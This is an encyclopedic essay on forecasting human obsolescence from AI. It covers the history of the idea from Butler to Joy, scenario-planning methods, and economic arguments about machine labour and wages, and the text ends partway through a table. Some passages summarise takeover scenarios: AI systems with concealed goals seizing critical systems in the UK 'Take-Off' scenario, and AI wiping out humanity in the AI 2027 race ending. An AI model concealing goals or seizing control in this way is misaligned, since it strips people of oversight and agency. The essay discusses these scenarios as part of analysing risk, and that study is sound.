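# Speculative forecasting about AI and the future obsolescence of humans

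## What does it mean for humans to become obsolete?

Human obsolescence is a condition in which people are no longer needed for the functions they now perform. The phrase covers several imagined futures, in which machines do the paid work, run the institutions, or outlast humanity. Writers have discussed such futures since the 1860s, and progress in artificial intelligence has since moved the subject from satire and science fiction into economics, philosophy and AI research. Some writers fear the prospect, some doubt it, and a few welcome at least part of it. The philosopher John Danaher, for example, argues that people should be glad to lose their jobs to machines.

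Something is obsolete when people no longer depend on it, even if it still works, like candles in most households. Calling humans obsolete in this sense does not judge their worth. The claim also has to specify what they are no longer needed for and who no longer needs them. A firm may stop needing its clerks while the clerks' children need them as much as ever.

### Three forms that come apart

Loss of economic role means human labour no longer earns a living wage, because machines do the work better or more cheaply. Loss of influence, which many authors call disempowerment, means people can no longer steer the economy, the state or culture, even if they live comfortably. Replacement means humans die out, or AI systems succeed them as the beings that shape the future.

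Everyday cases show that these are separate, though they are easy to confuse. A pensioner has no job but can still vote, sue her landlord or stand for the council. A well-kept pet has food, medical care and perhaps love, but its owner chooses where it lives and whether it breeds. Neither case is a perfect model. The pensioner lives on what other people produce and votes in an electorate full of people who work, so her example doesn't show that a whole population could live as she does and keep a vote that counts.

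People can also keep their jobs but lose control over society, just as servants can be fully employed and have no say in how the house is run. An AI-caused disaster could in principle kill a population that was employed and self-governing until it happened.

### What human agency is, and how far anyone can measure it

Human agency is people's practical ability to set aims, contest decisions and change the arrangements they live under. A parliament may have the legal right to switch off the software that runs the food supply, but it has little practical ability to do so if that would starve the country. Delegation does not by itself reduce agency. An airline passenger lets the pilot fly and can still choose another airline.

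Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the idea some formal shape. Their October paper is a failure-mode analysis, meaning that they trace how an initial failure could spread and which barriers would have to give way before the damage became permanent. They put no probability on the result. They write human agency at time $t$ as a number:

$$H_{\text{agency}}(t) \in [0,1]$$

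Zero means no meaningful agency and one means strong, effective influence. They don't score any actual society, and they warn that the interval isn't a calibrated scale and doesn't provide a universal threshold. It shows little more than whether agency is higher or lower.

Permanent disempowerment, on their definition, takes more than a low score. People must have lost meaningful influence, and every realistic means of restoring it must be gone for good. A country that hands its power grid and its courts to software for ten years, and can take them back, does not qualify. To express this, Sienicki and Sienicki add a conditional probability:

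$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^{c} \mid F)$$

Here $F$ is some hazardous process involving AI, $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of agency, and the superscript $c$ means that this loss does not happen. So $Q$ is the chance that people keep or regain their agency once the process is under way. An occupied country that expects liberation has a low $H$ and a high $Q$. The reverse could be true of a contented democracy if it were partway through a change that will probably leave its people no way to regain their agency. Showing that a loss is permanent takes more than $H$ and $Q$. It takes an argument about why people could never regain their agency, because a very long loss looks the same as a permanent one until it ends.

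Sienicki and Sienicki leave open the value questions that a reader would want such a scale to address: which forms of influence matter, whose interests count, how influence is spread among people, and which decisions remain open to challenge. A score of 0.5 could describe a country where every adult has half the say that citizens have now, or one where half the adults have a full say and the rest have none. Few people would call these equally good, and better measurement won't settle how to rank them. Nor will it settle whether a town that runs its own schools but has no voice on war is freer than a town in the opposite position.

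Replacement raises its own question about values, because not everyone agrees that biological extinction would end humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki assume it would, so they class it as an existential catastrophe. They concede that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would have to define continuity and redo the classification. At least one well-known author in the history of the idea believed successors could do so.

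### From Butler to Joy

The history usually starts with *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler, later a novelist, published in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler signed it "Cellarius" and applied Darwin's theory to machinery. He wrote that small watches descend from bulky clocks, and that usefulness to man shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He concluded that people were building their own successors as rulers of the earth. Butler expected humans to survive under these successors and even improve, as horses and dogs have under man. He thought the machines would treat people kindly out of self-interest, because they would depend on them for feeding, repair and reproduction. Humans would become obsolete almost entirely in the sense of losing influence, since they would have more work than before. Butler closed by urging the destruction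 of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of the letter he meant.

Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, brought it into computing. The talk was for The '51 Society, a radio discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. Turing thought that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them at some stage to take control in the manner of *Erewhon*. He too had loss of influence in mind. (The phrase "the obsolescence of man" has a separate origin, in the title of a 1956 book by the philosopher Günther Anders.)

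The mathematician I. J. Good was more hopeful. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In this scenario inventors become obsolete, so some of the most skilled people lose their economic role. People could also lose influence if the machine were not docile, but Good did not dwell on that possibility.

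With the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), obsolescence comes to mean replacement. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) quotes him predicting that "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Moravec also imagined people moving their minds into machines through an operation in which a robot surgeon would replace brain tissue with a simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stayed awake. He did not regard any of this as a loss. In a 1995 Wired interview, archived by Elon University, he rejected the word "demise" and compared robots to a new generation of children. Leithauser, however, suspected that humans might make themselves extinct on the day they became immortal.

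*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) touches on all three forms. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected automation to take increasingly high-level jobs until true technological unemployment arrived, and he treated this as a symptom of a larger change. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to follow, and the human era to end soon afterwards. He thought physical extinction was possible but not necessarily the most frightening outcome, and asked readers to consider how humans treat animals. He also complained that Good had missed the disturbing part, which was that a machine with such intelligence would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

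In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), one form of obsolescence leads to the next. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, worried that he might be helping to build technology that "may replace our species". His worry extended to genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He quoted at length a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which he had read before learning that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski supposed that machines do everything better than people, and considered two cases. If machines make the decisions, people gradually become so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide. If a small elite keeps control, the rest of humanity has no work to offer and survives only if the elite allows it, perhaps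 as something like domestic animals.

Joy paired this with a passage from Moravec's later book *Robot*, in which competing robot industries bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans cannot afford to live. Moravec conceded that taxes on the robots' output might support people comfortably, perhaps for a long time. In that version, humans go extinct because they lose economically, and how quickly depends on politics. When Joy described his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Whether that is reassuring depends largely on which form of obsolescence is meant.

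### Five kinds of claim about the future

These writers made different kinds of claims, and a reader who treats every sentence about the future as a prediction will misjudge most of them. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date attached. A projection is a claim about what follows if certain assumptions hold. A scenario is a possible course of events, though not necessarily the most likely one. A bare possibility is the claim that nothing rules an outcome out, and a recommendation is a claim about what someone should do. The table expresses one idea in all five forms, using invented numbers.

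| Kind of claim | The thought in that form | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 20 per cent chance that by 2060 most adults will be unable to earn a living wage, because machines do their work better or more cheaply. | The outcome, taken together with the forecaster's record on other questions |
| Projection | If machine labour keeps getting cheaper at today's rate and people find no new kinds of work, most adults will be unable to earn a living wage by 2060. | An error in the derivation; a false assumption makes the projection irrelevant, though not invalid |
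| Scenario | Firms automate office work, cheap robots follow, machines take the new jobs as well, and by 2060 most adults cannot earn a living wage. | Steps that contradict each other, or a step that nobody involved would have reason to take |
| Bare possibility | Machines could one day leave most adults unable to earn a living wage. | Proof that something rules it out |
| Recommendation | Governments should prepare now for a time when most adults cannot earn a living wage. | The cost, a better use of the money, or a different view of what governments owe people |

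A single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 20 per cent. If the event happens, the forecaster looks worse than a rival who gave it 70 per cent, but only a run of forecasts can show whether the things she calls 20 per cent likely happen about one time in five. A recommendation can be sound even if the event never happens, as with fire insurance on a house that does not burn. Bare possibilities are the easiest of the five to assert because almost nothing counts against them, and for the same reason a reader learns very little from them.

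Vinge made a proper forecast when he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Joy made a projection that machines in 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 if computing kept pace with Moore's law. Doubling every eighteen months for thirty years gives twenty doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase. Kaczynski's passage presents two scenarios, and Butler's call for war on the machines is, at face value, a recommendation.

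A problem arises when an author moves from one kind of claim to another without justifying the step. Joy's projection concerns hardware, so to predict a robot species he also needs the premise that enough computing power makes intelligent machines feasible. Vinge had already described how that premise might fail. A minority at a 1992 workshop conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, in which case the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and the runaway might never come. Vinge also makes a leap when he writes that if the Singularity can happen, it will. But he gives a reason that a sceptic can challenge, which is that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. Sienicki and Sienicki are more careful than most, and explicitly warn against confusing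 the possibilities they examine with established forecasts.

### Why the subject is hard to study

An airline regulator can estimate the risk of a crash from the record of past flights and crashes. Humanity would become obsolete at most once, so there is no frequency to measure. Any probability assigned to the event is someone's judgement, which repeated trials cannot correct.

Human obsolescence also has no close precedent. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for the period after the Singularity, and the analogies in this literature lead to different predictions. Butler compared humans to horses and dogs and predicted that machines would treat us kindly. Moravec compared us to the marsupials of South America, most of which, by his account, died out within a few thousand years after northern mammals crossed the Panama isthmus. Both analogies involve a stronger species meeting a weaker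 one. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the machines would still need us, which is most of what we would use the analogies to find out.

Long-range forecasts are also hard to learn from, because people get better at forecasting by finding out that they were wrong. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, so his error took 35 years to show. The range of dates Vinge predicted ends 37 years after he made his forecast. Forecasts that humans will lose influence may be even harder to check, because the loss could happen gradually, with no agreed starting date, and people might dispute for decades whether it had happened.

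Researchers can break a long scenario into steps and test some of them separately, such as whether a given kind of work is passing to machines or whether officials still overrule the software that advises them. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend this approach but require separate evidence for each step, because good evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

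## How are scenarios of the future written?

Authors write scenarios in several ways, and their choice of method affects which futures they describe. Exploratory scenarios start from the present and trace where it could lead. Normative scenarios start from a wanted or feared end and trace how people could reach or avoid it. Planners in defence and the oil industry developed the best-known exploratory techniques decades before anyone applied them to AI.

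### From nuclear war to the price of oil

According to strategy+business, Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, began telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Like anyone who writes about human obsolescence, he had hardly any past cases to learn from. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn later co-founded, describes scenarios as artificial "case histories" that partly fill this gap. Writing a scenario also forces analysts to work through details they could skip if they wrote only in abstract terms.

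The Hudson Institute argued that nobody can be sure whether a scenario is divorced from reality when the future it describes hasn't happened yet, so critics should attack particular scenarios rather than the method. A scenario should start from a reasonable version of the present and show people behaving plausibly. But an author who writes only the most plausible scenarios will also go wrong, because real history often doesn't follow the most plausible course.

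Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French subsidiary, knew of Kahn's approach and tried it on his own company around 1970. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes picking two things Shell could not predict: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up its oil market. Two possibilities for each gave four scenarios. The scenarios were of little use because each pointed to an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted.

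Working out which events only looked uncertain helped more. Wack gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who hears of it knows that something extraordinary will happen in the cities downstream a few days later. He called such events predetermined elements. To find them in the oil market, his team looked at what each producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more from oil than its government could usefully spend, so it had little reason to pump as much as the importing countries were counting on. The planners concluded that supply would tighten and prices would rise steeply, though they could not say exactly when.

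In September 1972, Shell's planners showed the company's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, a supply crisis arrived in 1975. The other assumed, as many of the managers did, that there would be enough oil, and spelled out what would have to happen for them to be right. One scenario in this second family required three very unlikely things. Oil companies would have to find very large reserves in every promising region at once, when Shell's own staff gave each region about a 30 per cent chance. (If there were three such regions with independent chances, the chance of success in all three would be less than 3 per cent.) Producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers. And there could be no war, accident or surge in demand, because nobody would have any spare capacity.

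The oil crisis came in the autumn of 1973, earlier than Shell's planners had assumed. Scenario planning became famous through this episode, but Wack, who ran the project, admits that in the months after the presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Harvard Business Review (2013) later judged that planning in Shell's style was never really about predicting the future. The episode is a single success, and the best account of it is Wack's own, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

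Planners today usually choose a few drivers, the factors that distinguish one future from another. They combine the drivers, write three to five stories, and then judge the result. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the usual tests from earlier writers. A scenario is plausible if it could happen, internally consistent if its parts do not contradict each other, relevant if it bears on a decision the reader faces, and challenging if it goes against what the reader's organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, not just in the details of one base case. Relevance and challenge depend on the audience. A story in which software replaces most clerks might challenge a finance ministry but match what an AI company already expects.

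### Combining more than two factors

Two factors with two values each give four combinations, which fit in a two-by-two grid. For more factors or values, planners use morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. The analyst lists the important factors, gives each a few possible values, forms every combination, and removes those whose values cannot occur together. Here is a small invented example about AI and work.

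| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Progress in AI | slow; steady; fast |
| What AI does at work | helps staff; does some jobs alone; does nearly all jobs |
| Who controls the best systems | one firm; several firms; governments |

Three factors with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Suppose the analyst decides that slow progress is inconsistent with AI doing nearly all jobs. That pair of values occurs in three combinations, one for each answer to who controls the systems, so removing it leaves 24. If she also decides that governments would never let AI systems they control do nearly all jobs, she removes that pair too. It also occurs in three combinations, but one of them was already removed, so 22 remain.

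Judging pairs saves her no work in this small case, because there are 27 pairs of values and 27 combinations. With ten factors of three values each, there would be 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs. However, judging only pairs misses conflicts that arise only among three values at once.

The technique is good at finding combinations that nobody would have thought of, but the analyst has to judge which ones are inconsistent. She might rule out slow progress combined with AI doing nearly all jobs, though this could perhaps happen if firms spent decades reorganising work around mediocre systems. Ruling it out removes every future in which people lose their economic role slowly, and people who read only the finished stories won't know that she considered it.

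### Two official-looking sets of AI futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, updates a set of scenarios the office wrote in 2023. The 2023 team, drawing on more than 70 experts, chose five critical uncertainties, covering AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13 by checking outcomes against each other, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

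For the 2026 edition the office kept most of this framework but made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty. It scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 and rewrote all the stories. They differ a good deal in what happens to human work:

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens to work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mostly confined to junior and routine roles |
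| Open Frontier | The same | Considerable displacement |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Some displacement, many new jobs, people still involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | The same | A large share of cognitive workers displaced |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread displacement, while AI systems with concealed goals gain control of critical systems |

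AI is about equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but in Augmented Growth people keep their place at work because of social attitudes, law and shortages of computing power. On this view, a forecast of what AI can do isn't enough to predict how many people will lose their jobs.

Some features of the scenarios reflect their purpose and are not evidence about the future. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can use them to test policies, which makes several of them grimmer than the Government Office for Science may expect. The office added Augmented Growth partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It also defined the lowest capability score as AI that is substantially better than today's, so AI improves in every scenario. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption,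 though it acknowledges that law, habit or restricted access could prevent this. The office states all of this openly and did not estimate any likelihoods, but a minister who reads only the summaries might take the number of scenarios with heavy job losses as a sign of how likely those losses are.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a similar exercise, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, in July 2025. It contains five core scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI improves quickly or gradually, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop it.

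That simple layout comes from a much larger grid. CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine that it considered fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG describes four rules for excluding combinations. One is that the United States and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI had begun to automate AI research. Applying the four rules to the full grid leaves 210 combinations. CFG reduced these to about ten, a number it thought readers could cope with, mainly by grouping similar futures and asking which ones mattered most to policymakers.

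One exclusion had nothing to do with consistency. CFG left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It gave its reason, which was that misuse is more relevant to policy, and said that the omitted future was not unlikely. A reader who sees misuse follow open release in the stories could easily mistake this for a finding. (The code that CFG printed beside this exclusion in fact marks the opposite case, in which safeguards against misuse fail. It is probably a slip in the write-up, and readers can only catch such slips because CFG published its working.)

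CFG's treatment of jobs matters more for human obsolescence. Its original list of 25 factors included a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment because of AI. CFG dropped this factor because it judged that job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. This was a sensible way to keep the factors independent, but as a result no two futures in the grid differ only in how many people lose their jobs. The British team separated labour displacement from adoption, so its set is more useful for considering whether people could keep their jobs alongside very capable AI.

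The first draft of CFG's stories assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. Some of the 20 outside experts who reviewed it thought the two countries might instead stay in a long, tense rivalry, so CFG wrote an ending for each possibility.

Polyscene, which Abdelwahed and his co-authors presented in October 2026, is an attempt to automate this kind of work. An analyst describes the starting situation, the actors, what they want and what they can do. The program then searches for chains of events that pass the tests for a good scenario, and returns one story for each distinct outcome. The researchers tried it on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, with at most five events per story. Across eight scenarios, five of the fifteen pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs did fight within the next five years, and none of the ten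 pairs that the program left at peace did. This is weak evidence that the program can forecast, since the researchers designed the model after those wars had begun, and they offer the comparison as an illustration. In a second trial, on shipping routes, five events were too few for the program to reach the factory stoppages that followed the Red Sea attacks. Automation removes some biases of a workshop, such as a preference for familiar stories, but the program cannot produce an event that the analyst left out of the model.

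### Writing one period at a time

A grid of factors yields end states, but someone still has to explain how the world reaches them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors instead worked forward in time to an ending when they wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then asked what would follow from it and wrote the next period, continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the whole process.

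"AI 2027" drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, wargames in which players make the decisions of governments, companies and other actors. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Its authors say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. In the "race" ending they reached, AI systems wipe out humanity. They then wrote a "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

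The two endings were written for different reasons, so readers shouldn't treat them as equally likely. The authors reached the first by following their reasoning. They wrote the second because they wanted a better outcome, though they still had to make it believable and went through several versions.

This method's great strength is that it makes authors work out the order of events. Writing that AI will automate research and that governments will respond is much easier than saying which happens first and what the government knows at the time. *AI 2027* reports that painting the whole picture made its authors notice connections they had missed. They also wanted the story to be concrete enough for readers to check afterwards. Unlike most scenario planners, they say their goal is predictive accuracy, so the scenario is partly a forecast. When they published it, 2027 was the single most likely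 year in their estimates for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work), but their median dates were somewhat later.

Scenario writers make choices at every step, since each period could continue in more than one way. If a story has eight periods with three reasonable continuations each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible stories, and *AI 2027* presents two. Early choices also shape everything that follows. *AI 2027* assumes that the rivals of its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, are three to nine months behind, a detail most readers will have forgotten by the time it matters. The pressure to rush drives much of the plot, and a company with a three-year lead would have much less reason to rush.

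Wargames help scenario writers because players make moves that the author would not have thought of. They help less if the players share the author's picture of how AI companies and governments behave. Similarly, where CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* agree, they do not confirm each other independently, because Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were among CFG's expert reviewers, and CFG used that project's estimates as one of its upper bounds on computing power.

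### Following one technology through economic theory

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumes that brain emulation becomes cheap, then uses standard economics and social science to work out what sort of world would follow. His method draws little on Shell's or on storytelling. To emulate a human brain, someone scans it in enough detail to model its cells and runs the model on a computer. The resulting mind, which Hanson calls an "em", thinks and behaves much as the original person did. He doesn't need to explain how to design an intelligent machine, because the em copies an intelligence that already exists.

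He argues that anyone with the hardware can copy a skilled em, so the supply of skilled labour can grow almost without limit. As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, somebody has a reason to make another copy. Competition between the copies pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running one more em. People who do the same work have to accept about the same pay, which doesn't cover their food and housing because these cost much more than a share of a computer.

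In a hypothetical example, if an em costs one dollar an hour to run, and a person who is equally good at the job needs eight dollars an hour to live on, wages in that job will gradually fall towards one dollar. That covers the em's running costs but is too little for the person to live on, so she loses her economic role even though she is as skilled as before.

Hanson expects most humans to retire, live comfortably away from the crowded em cities, and have little to do with the main events of the age. Humans own almost everything when the em era begins, and he expects an em economy to double in size every month or so. Twelve doublings in a year would multiply the economy about 4,000 times, so a person whose small investments kept pace would soon be rich. People without property, insurance or anyone willing to support them would be in serious trouble. Hanson thinks the ems would probably respect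 human property, since they would rely on the same laws and contracts to deal with one another, but he doesn't treat this as guaranteed.

This approach is valuable because critics can see which assumptions to dispute. Someone who doubts that wages would fall has to deny that copying would be cheap, that ems could do the same jobs, or that employers would be free to compete. Hanson's choice of a fairly competitive and lightly regulated economy as his baseline matters a great deal, because a government that limited copying or set minimum wages for ems would change the result. He also chooses to trust existing theory, which economists developed by studying people who cannot copy themselves.

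The biggest choice is which technology to assume. AI companies have built their systems without scanning anybody's brain, so Hanson's chapters on how ems would live and feel may never apply. His argument about wages is more general. It applies to any machine workers that are cheap to copy and can do the same jobs as people, whether or not they began as human minds.

### Starting from the future one wants

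In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a normative scenario called "AI 2040: Plan A". The group called it a recommendation, meaning "what we think should happen, not what will happen", though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the reasoning behind the plan as being that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander more bluntly called the scenario a wish list.

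The delay still allows a lot of economic growth. In a footnote, the average person's real wealth increases roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, partly because of a "Citizen's Dividend", so people in this future do not depend on wages alone.

Reformers often describe the world they want and leave out how to get there. To write a normative scenario, they have to say who must agree to what, and in which order, so others can look for the weakest step. One reader did this in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, pointing out that the plan seems to need American leaders to have accepted by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence, and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China. The reader also asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies, since it would have strong political reasons to do so. A vaguer call for international cooperation would not have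 provoked these useful objections.

Another reader, in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, wondered who the document was for and suspected that much of it was too strange to persuade policymakers. The test of relevance applies here too, because a plan that depends on governments has to make sense to people in government, even if it is well reasoned.

A scenario written as a recommendation still depends on forecasts. Plan A depends on the claim that superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030. If it would not arrive until 2045 anyway, nobody would need a treaty to delay it until 2040. If it were coming in 2027, the governments in the story would act too late. A critic can therefore share all the values behind the plan and still reject it because they expect superintelligence at a different time.

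A critic who accepts every date in a scenario may still want a different ending. Plan A postpones superintelligence and then has people build it. Someone who thinks people should never build it would need a plan without that last step, and would have to explain how a ban could last indefinitely. Moravec, who thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, might have seen little reason to delay.

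## Could people lose their place in the economy?

In its general form, Robin Hanson's argument that cheap machine workers push down wages has four steps.

1. Machines become able to do every task that employers now pay people to do.
2. Once one such machine exists, further copies cost very little.
3. Employers choose the cheaper worker.
4. Wages therefore fall towards the cost of running a machine, which is less than people need to live on.

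Critics can attack the argument at each step. If machines can do most tasks but not a few essential ones, people who do those few might earn more than ever. Copying software costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips and electricity to run. Employers don't always get to choose the cheaper worker, since a country could require its judges to be human and a congregation could refuse a machine priest. If machines made food and clothing much cheaper, people might also be able to live on much lower wages, though this wouldn't help with things machines cannot make more of, such as land.

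### What happened to the horses

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, the Nobel laureate economist Leontief (1983) expected human workers to lose their importance in production, much as farm horses did when tractors arrived. In a longer passage that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reposted, he reasoned that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions.

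The US horse population fell by 85 per cent between 1910 and 1960, according to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. In 1910 horses were still indispensable for farming, transport and war, despite decades of rapid technological progress. Anyone who predicted from this record that horses would remain indispensable for the next fifty years would have been badly wrong. People make the same kind of argument when they point out that earlier machines did not cause lasting mass unemployment.

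Leontief (1979) used horses to show why productivity figures can mislead. The usual measure divides output by the number of workers. If a farm that once needed ten horses brings in the same harvest with two, output per horse rises fivefold, but eight horses are out of work.

So far people have done much better than horses. When US unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, Leontief's warning seemed to be coming true. But *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that unemployment has generally stayed far below that level since, and that median real wages have not fallen as he feared.

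The analogy also leaves out large differences between horses and people. Horses could not retrain, while a stable hand could become a mechanic. Horses owned nothing, and when a horse's work stopped paying for its feed, its owner decided what happened to it. People can own shares and houses, although how well ownership would protect them is a separate question. They can also vote for taxes on machines or for laws that reserve certain jobs for humans.

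However, retraining only helps if there is some other job that machines don't do more cheaply, and the first step of the argument is that there is no such job. Property and votes mainly affect what happens to people after their labour has lost its market value. They don't raise that value, except where voters restrict the machines. The horse analogy is therefore a better guide to wages than to how people would live.

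### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

Many economists answer the argument with comparative advantage, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the work where it gives up least. The economics blogger Smith (2024) applied this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. When he reposted the piece two years later, he stressed that he had only called such jobs possible, though many readers had taken him to say they were certain.

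Suppose an AI can write 100 units of code or give 50 units of care in an hour, and a person can write 1 unit of code or give 2 of care. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two units of code for every unit of care it provides, while the person gives up only half a unit. The person has the comparative advantage in care, so in Ricardo's model she provides care and the AI writes code.

Whether she can live on this also depends on the price of an hour of AI. Nobody will pay her more for a unit of care than the same unit would cost from the AI. The AI would take one twenty-fifth of an hour to provide the two units she provides in an hour, so her hourly wage cannot exceed one twenty-fifth of the AI's hourly price.

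| Price of one AI hour | Cost of a unit of care from the AI | Most the person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| $200 | $4 | $8 |
| $1,000 | $20 | $40 |

She has the same comparative advantage in every row. If she needs 8 dollars an hour to live on, she can support herself only if an AI hour costs at least 200 dollars. This is why *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that the theory doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. People could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks and earn a fraction of what they earn now.

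The main dispute is whether AI will stay scarce. Econlib, an economics website, defends the optimistic view by noting that people have limited time and AI has limited computing power. If every hour of AI work already has an extremely valuable use, nobody will want to use one for care that a person could give. But if an hour of AI work sells for 1,000 dollars and costs 1 dollar to supply, companies have a strong reason to build more data centres. The price can stay high only if something stops them or demand keeps growing as fast as supply.

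The textbook version of Ricardo's example assumes that each country has a fixed number of workers, whereas an AI workforce can be expanded by buying more servers. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues more broadly that Smith relies on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the situation the model was made for. I think this objection is right about the standard example, but it doesn't show that AI will be cheap.

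Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, argues that AI agents are a technology for turning compute into work, so the wage for mental work depends on how easily firms can get more compute. Many people instead treat agents as workers in unlimited supply and conclude that they must drive that wage to zero. Zhu considers this conclusion partly correct but the reasoning behind it wrong.

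Scarcity could also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. The person in the example can charge more for care if AI is expensive because chips are hard to make. But if AI is expensive because AI companies have bought up the land and energy, her rent and heating bills may rise faster than her wage. Moravec imagined robot industries pricing people out in this way.

### Korinek and Suh: do the human tasks run out?

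In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) turn the argument into a formal model. They divide all work into very small tasks that differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and this level rises steadily over time. People can do all the tasks. The tasks are complements, meaning a lot of one can't easily make up for a lack of another, just as extra wheels don't help a car without an engine.

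This last assumption is why automation can raise wages. When machines take over some tasks, people move to the remaining ones, and what the machines produce makes those tasks more valuable. But as fewer tasks remain for people, more workers crowd into each one. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks need, and some have to do the same work as machines for the same return.

If $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ the amount of labour and $\Phi$ the share of tasks machines can do, labour stays scarce as long as

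$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

With equal amounts of capital and labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do half the tasks, but with ten times as much capital as labour, this happens at about 91 per cent. Wages start to fall before this point, and the fall can be steep. In one example with plentiful capital and strongly complementary tasks, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80 per cent of the tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent.

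As automation advances, people also save and build more machines, which makes labour scarcer again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and this build-up of capital. They simulate four versions, two of which use Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AI able to do everything people can might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
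| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | They keep rising, as output grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
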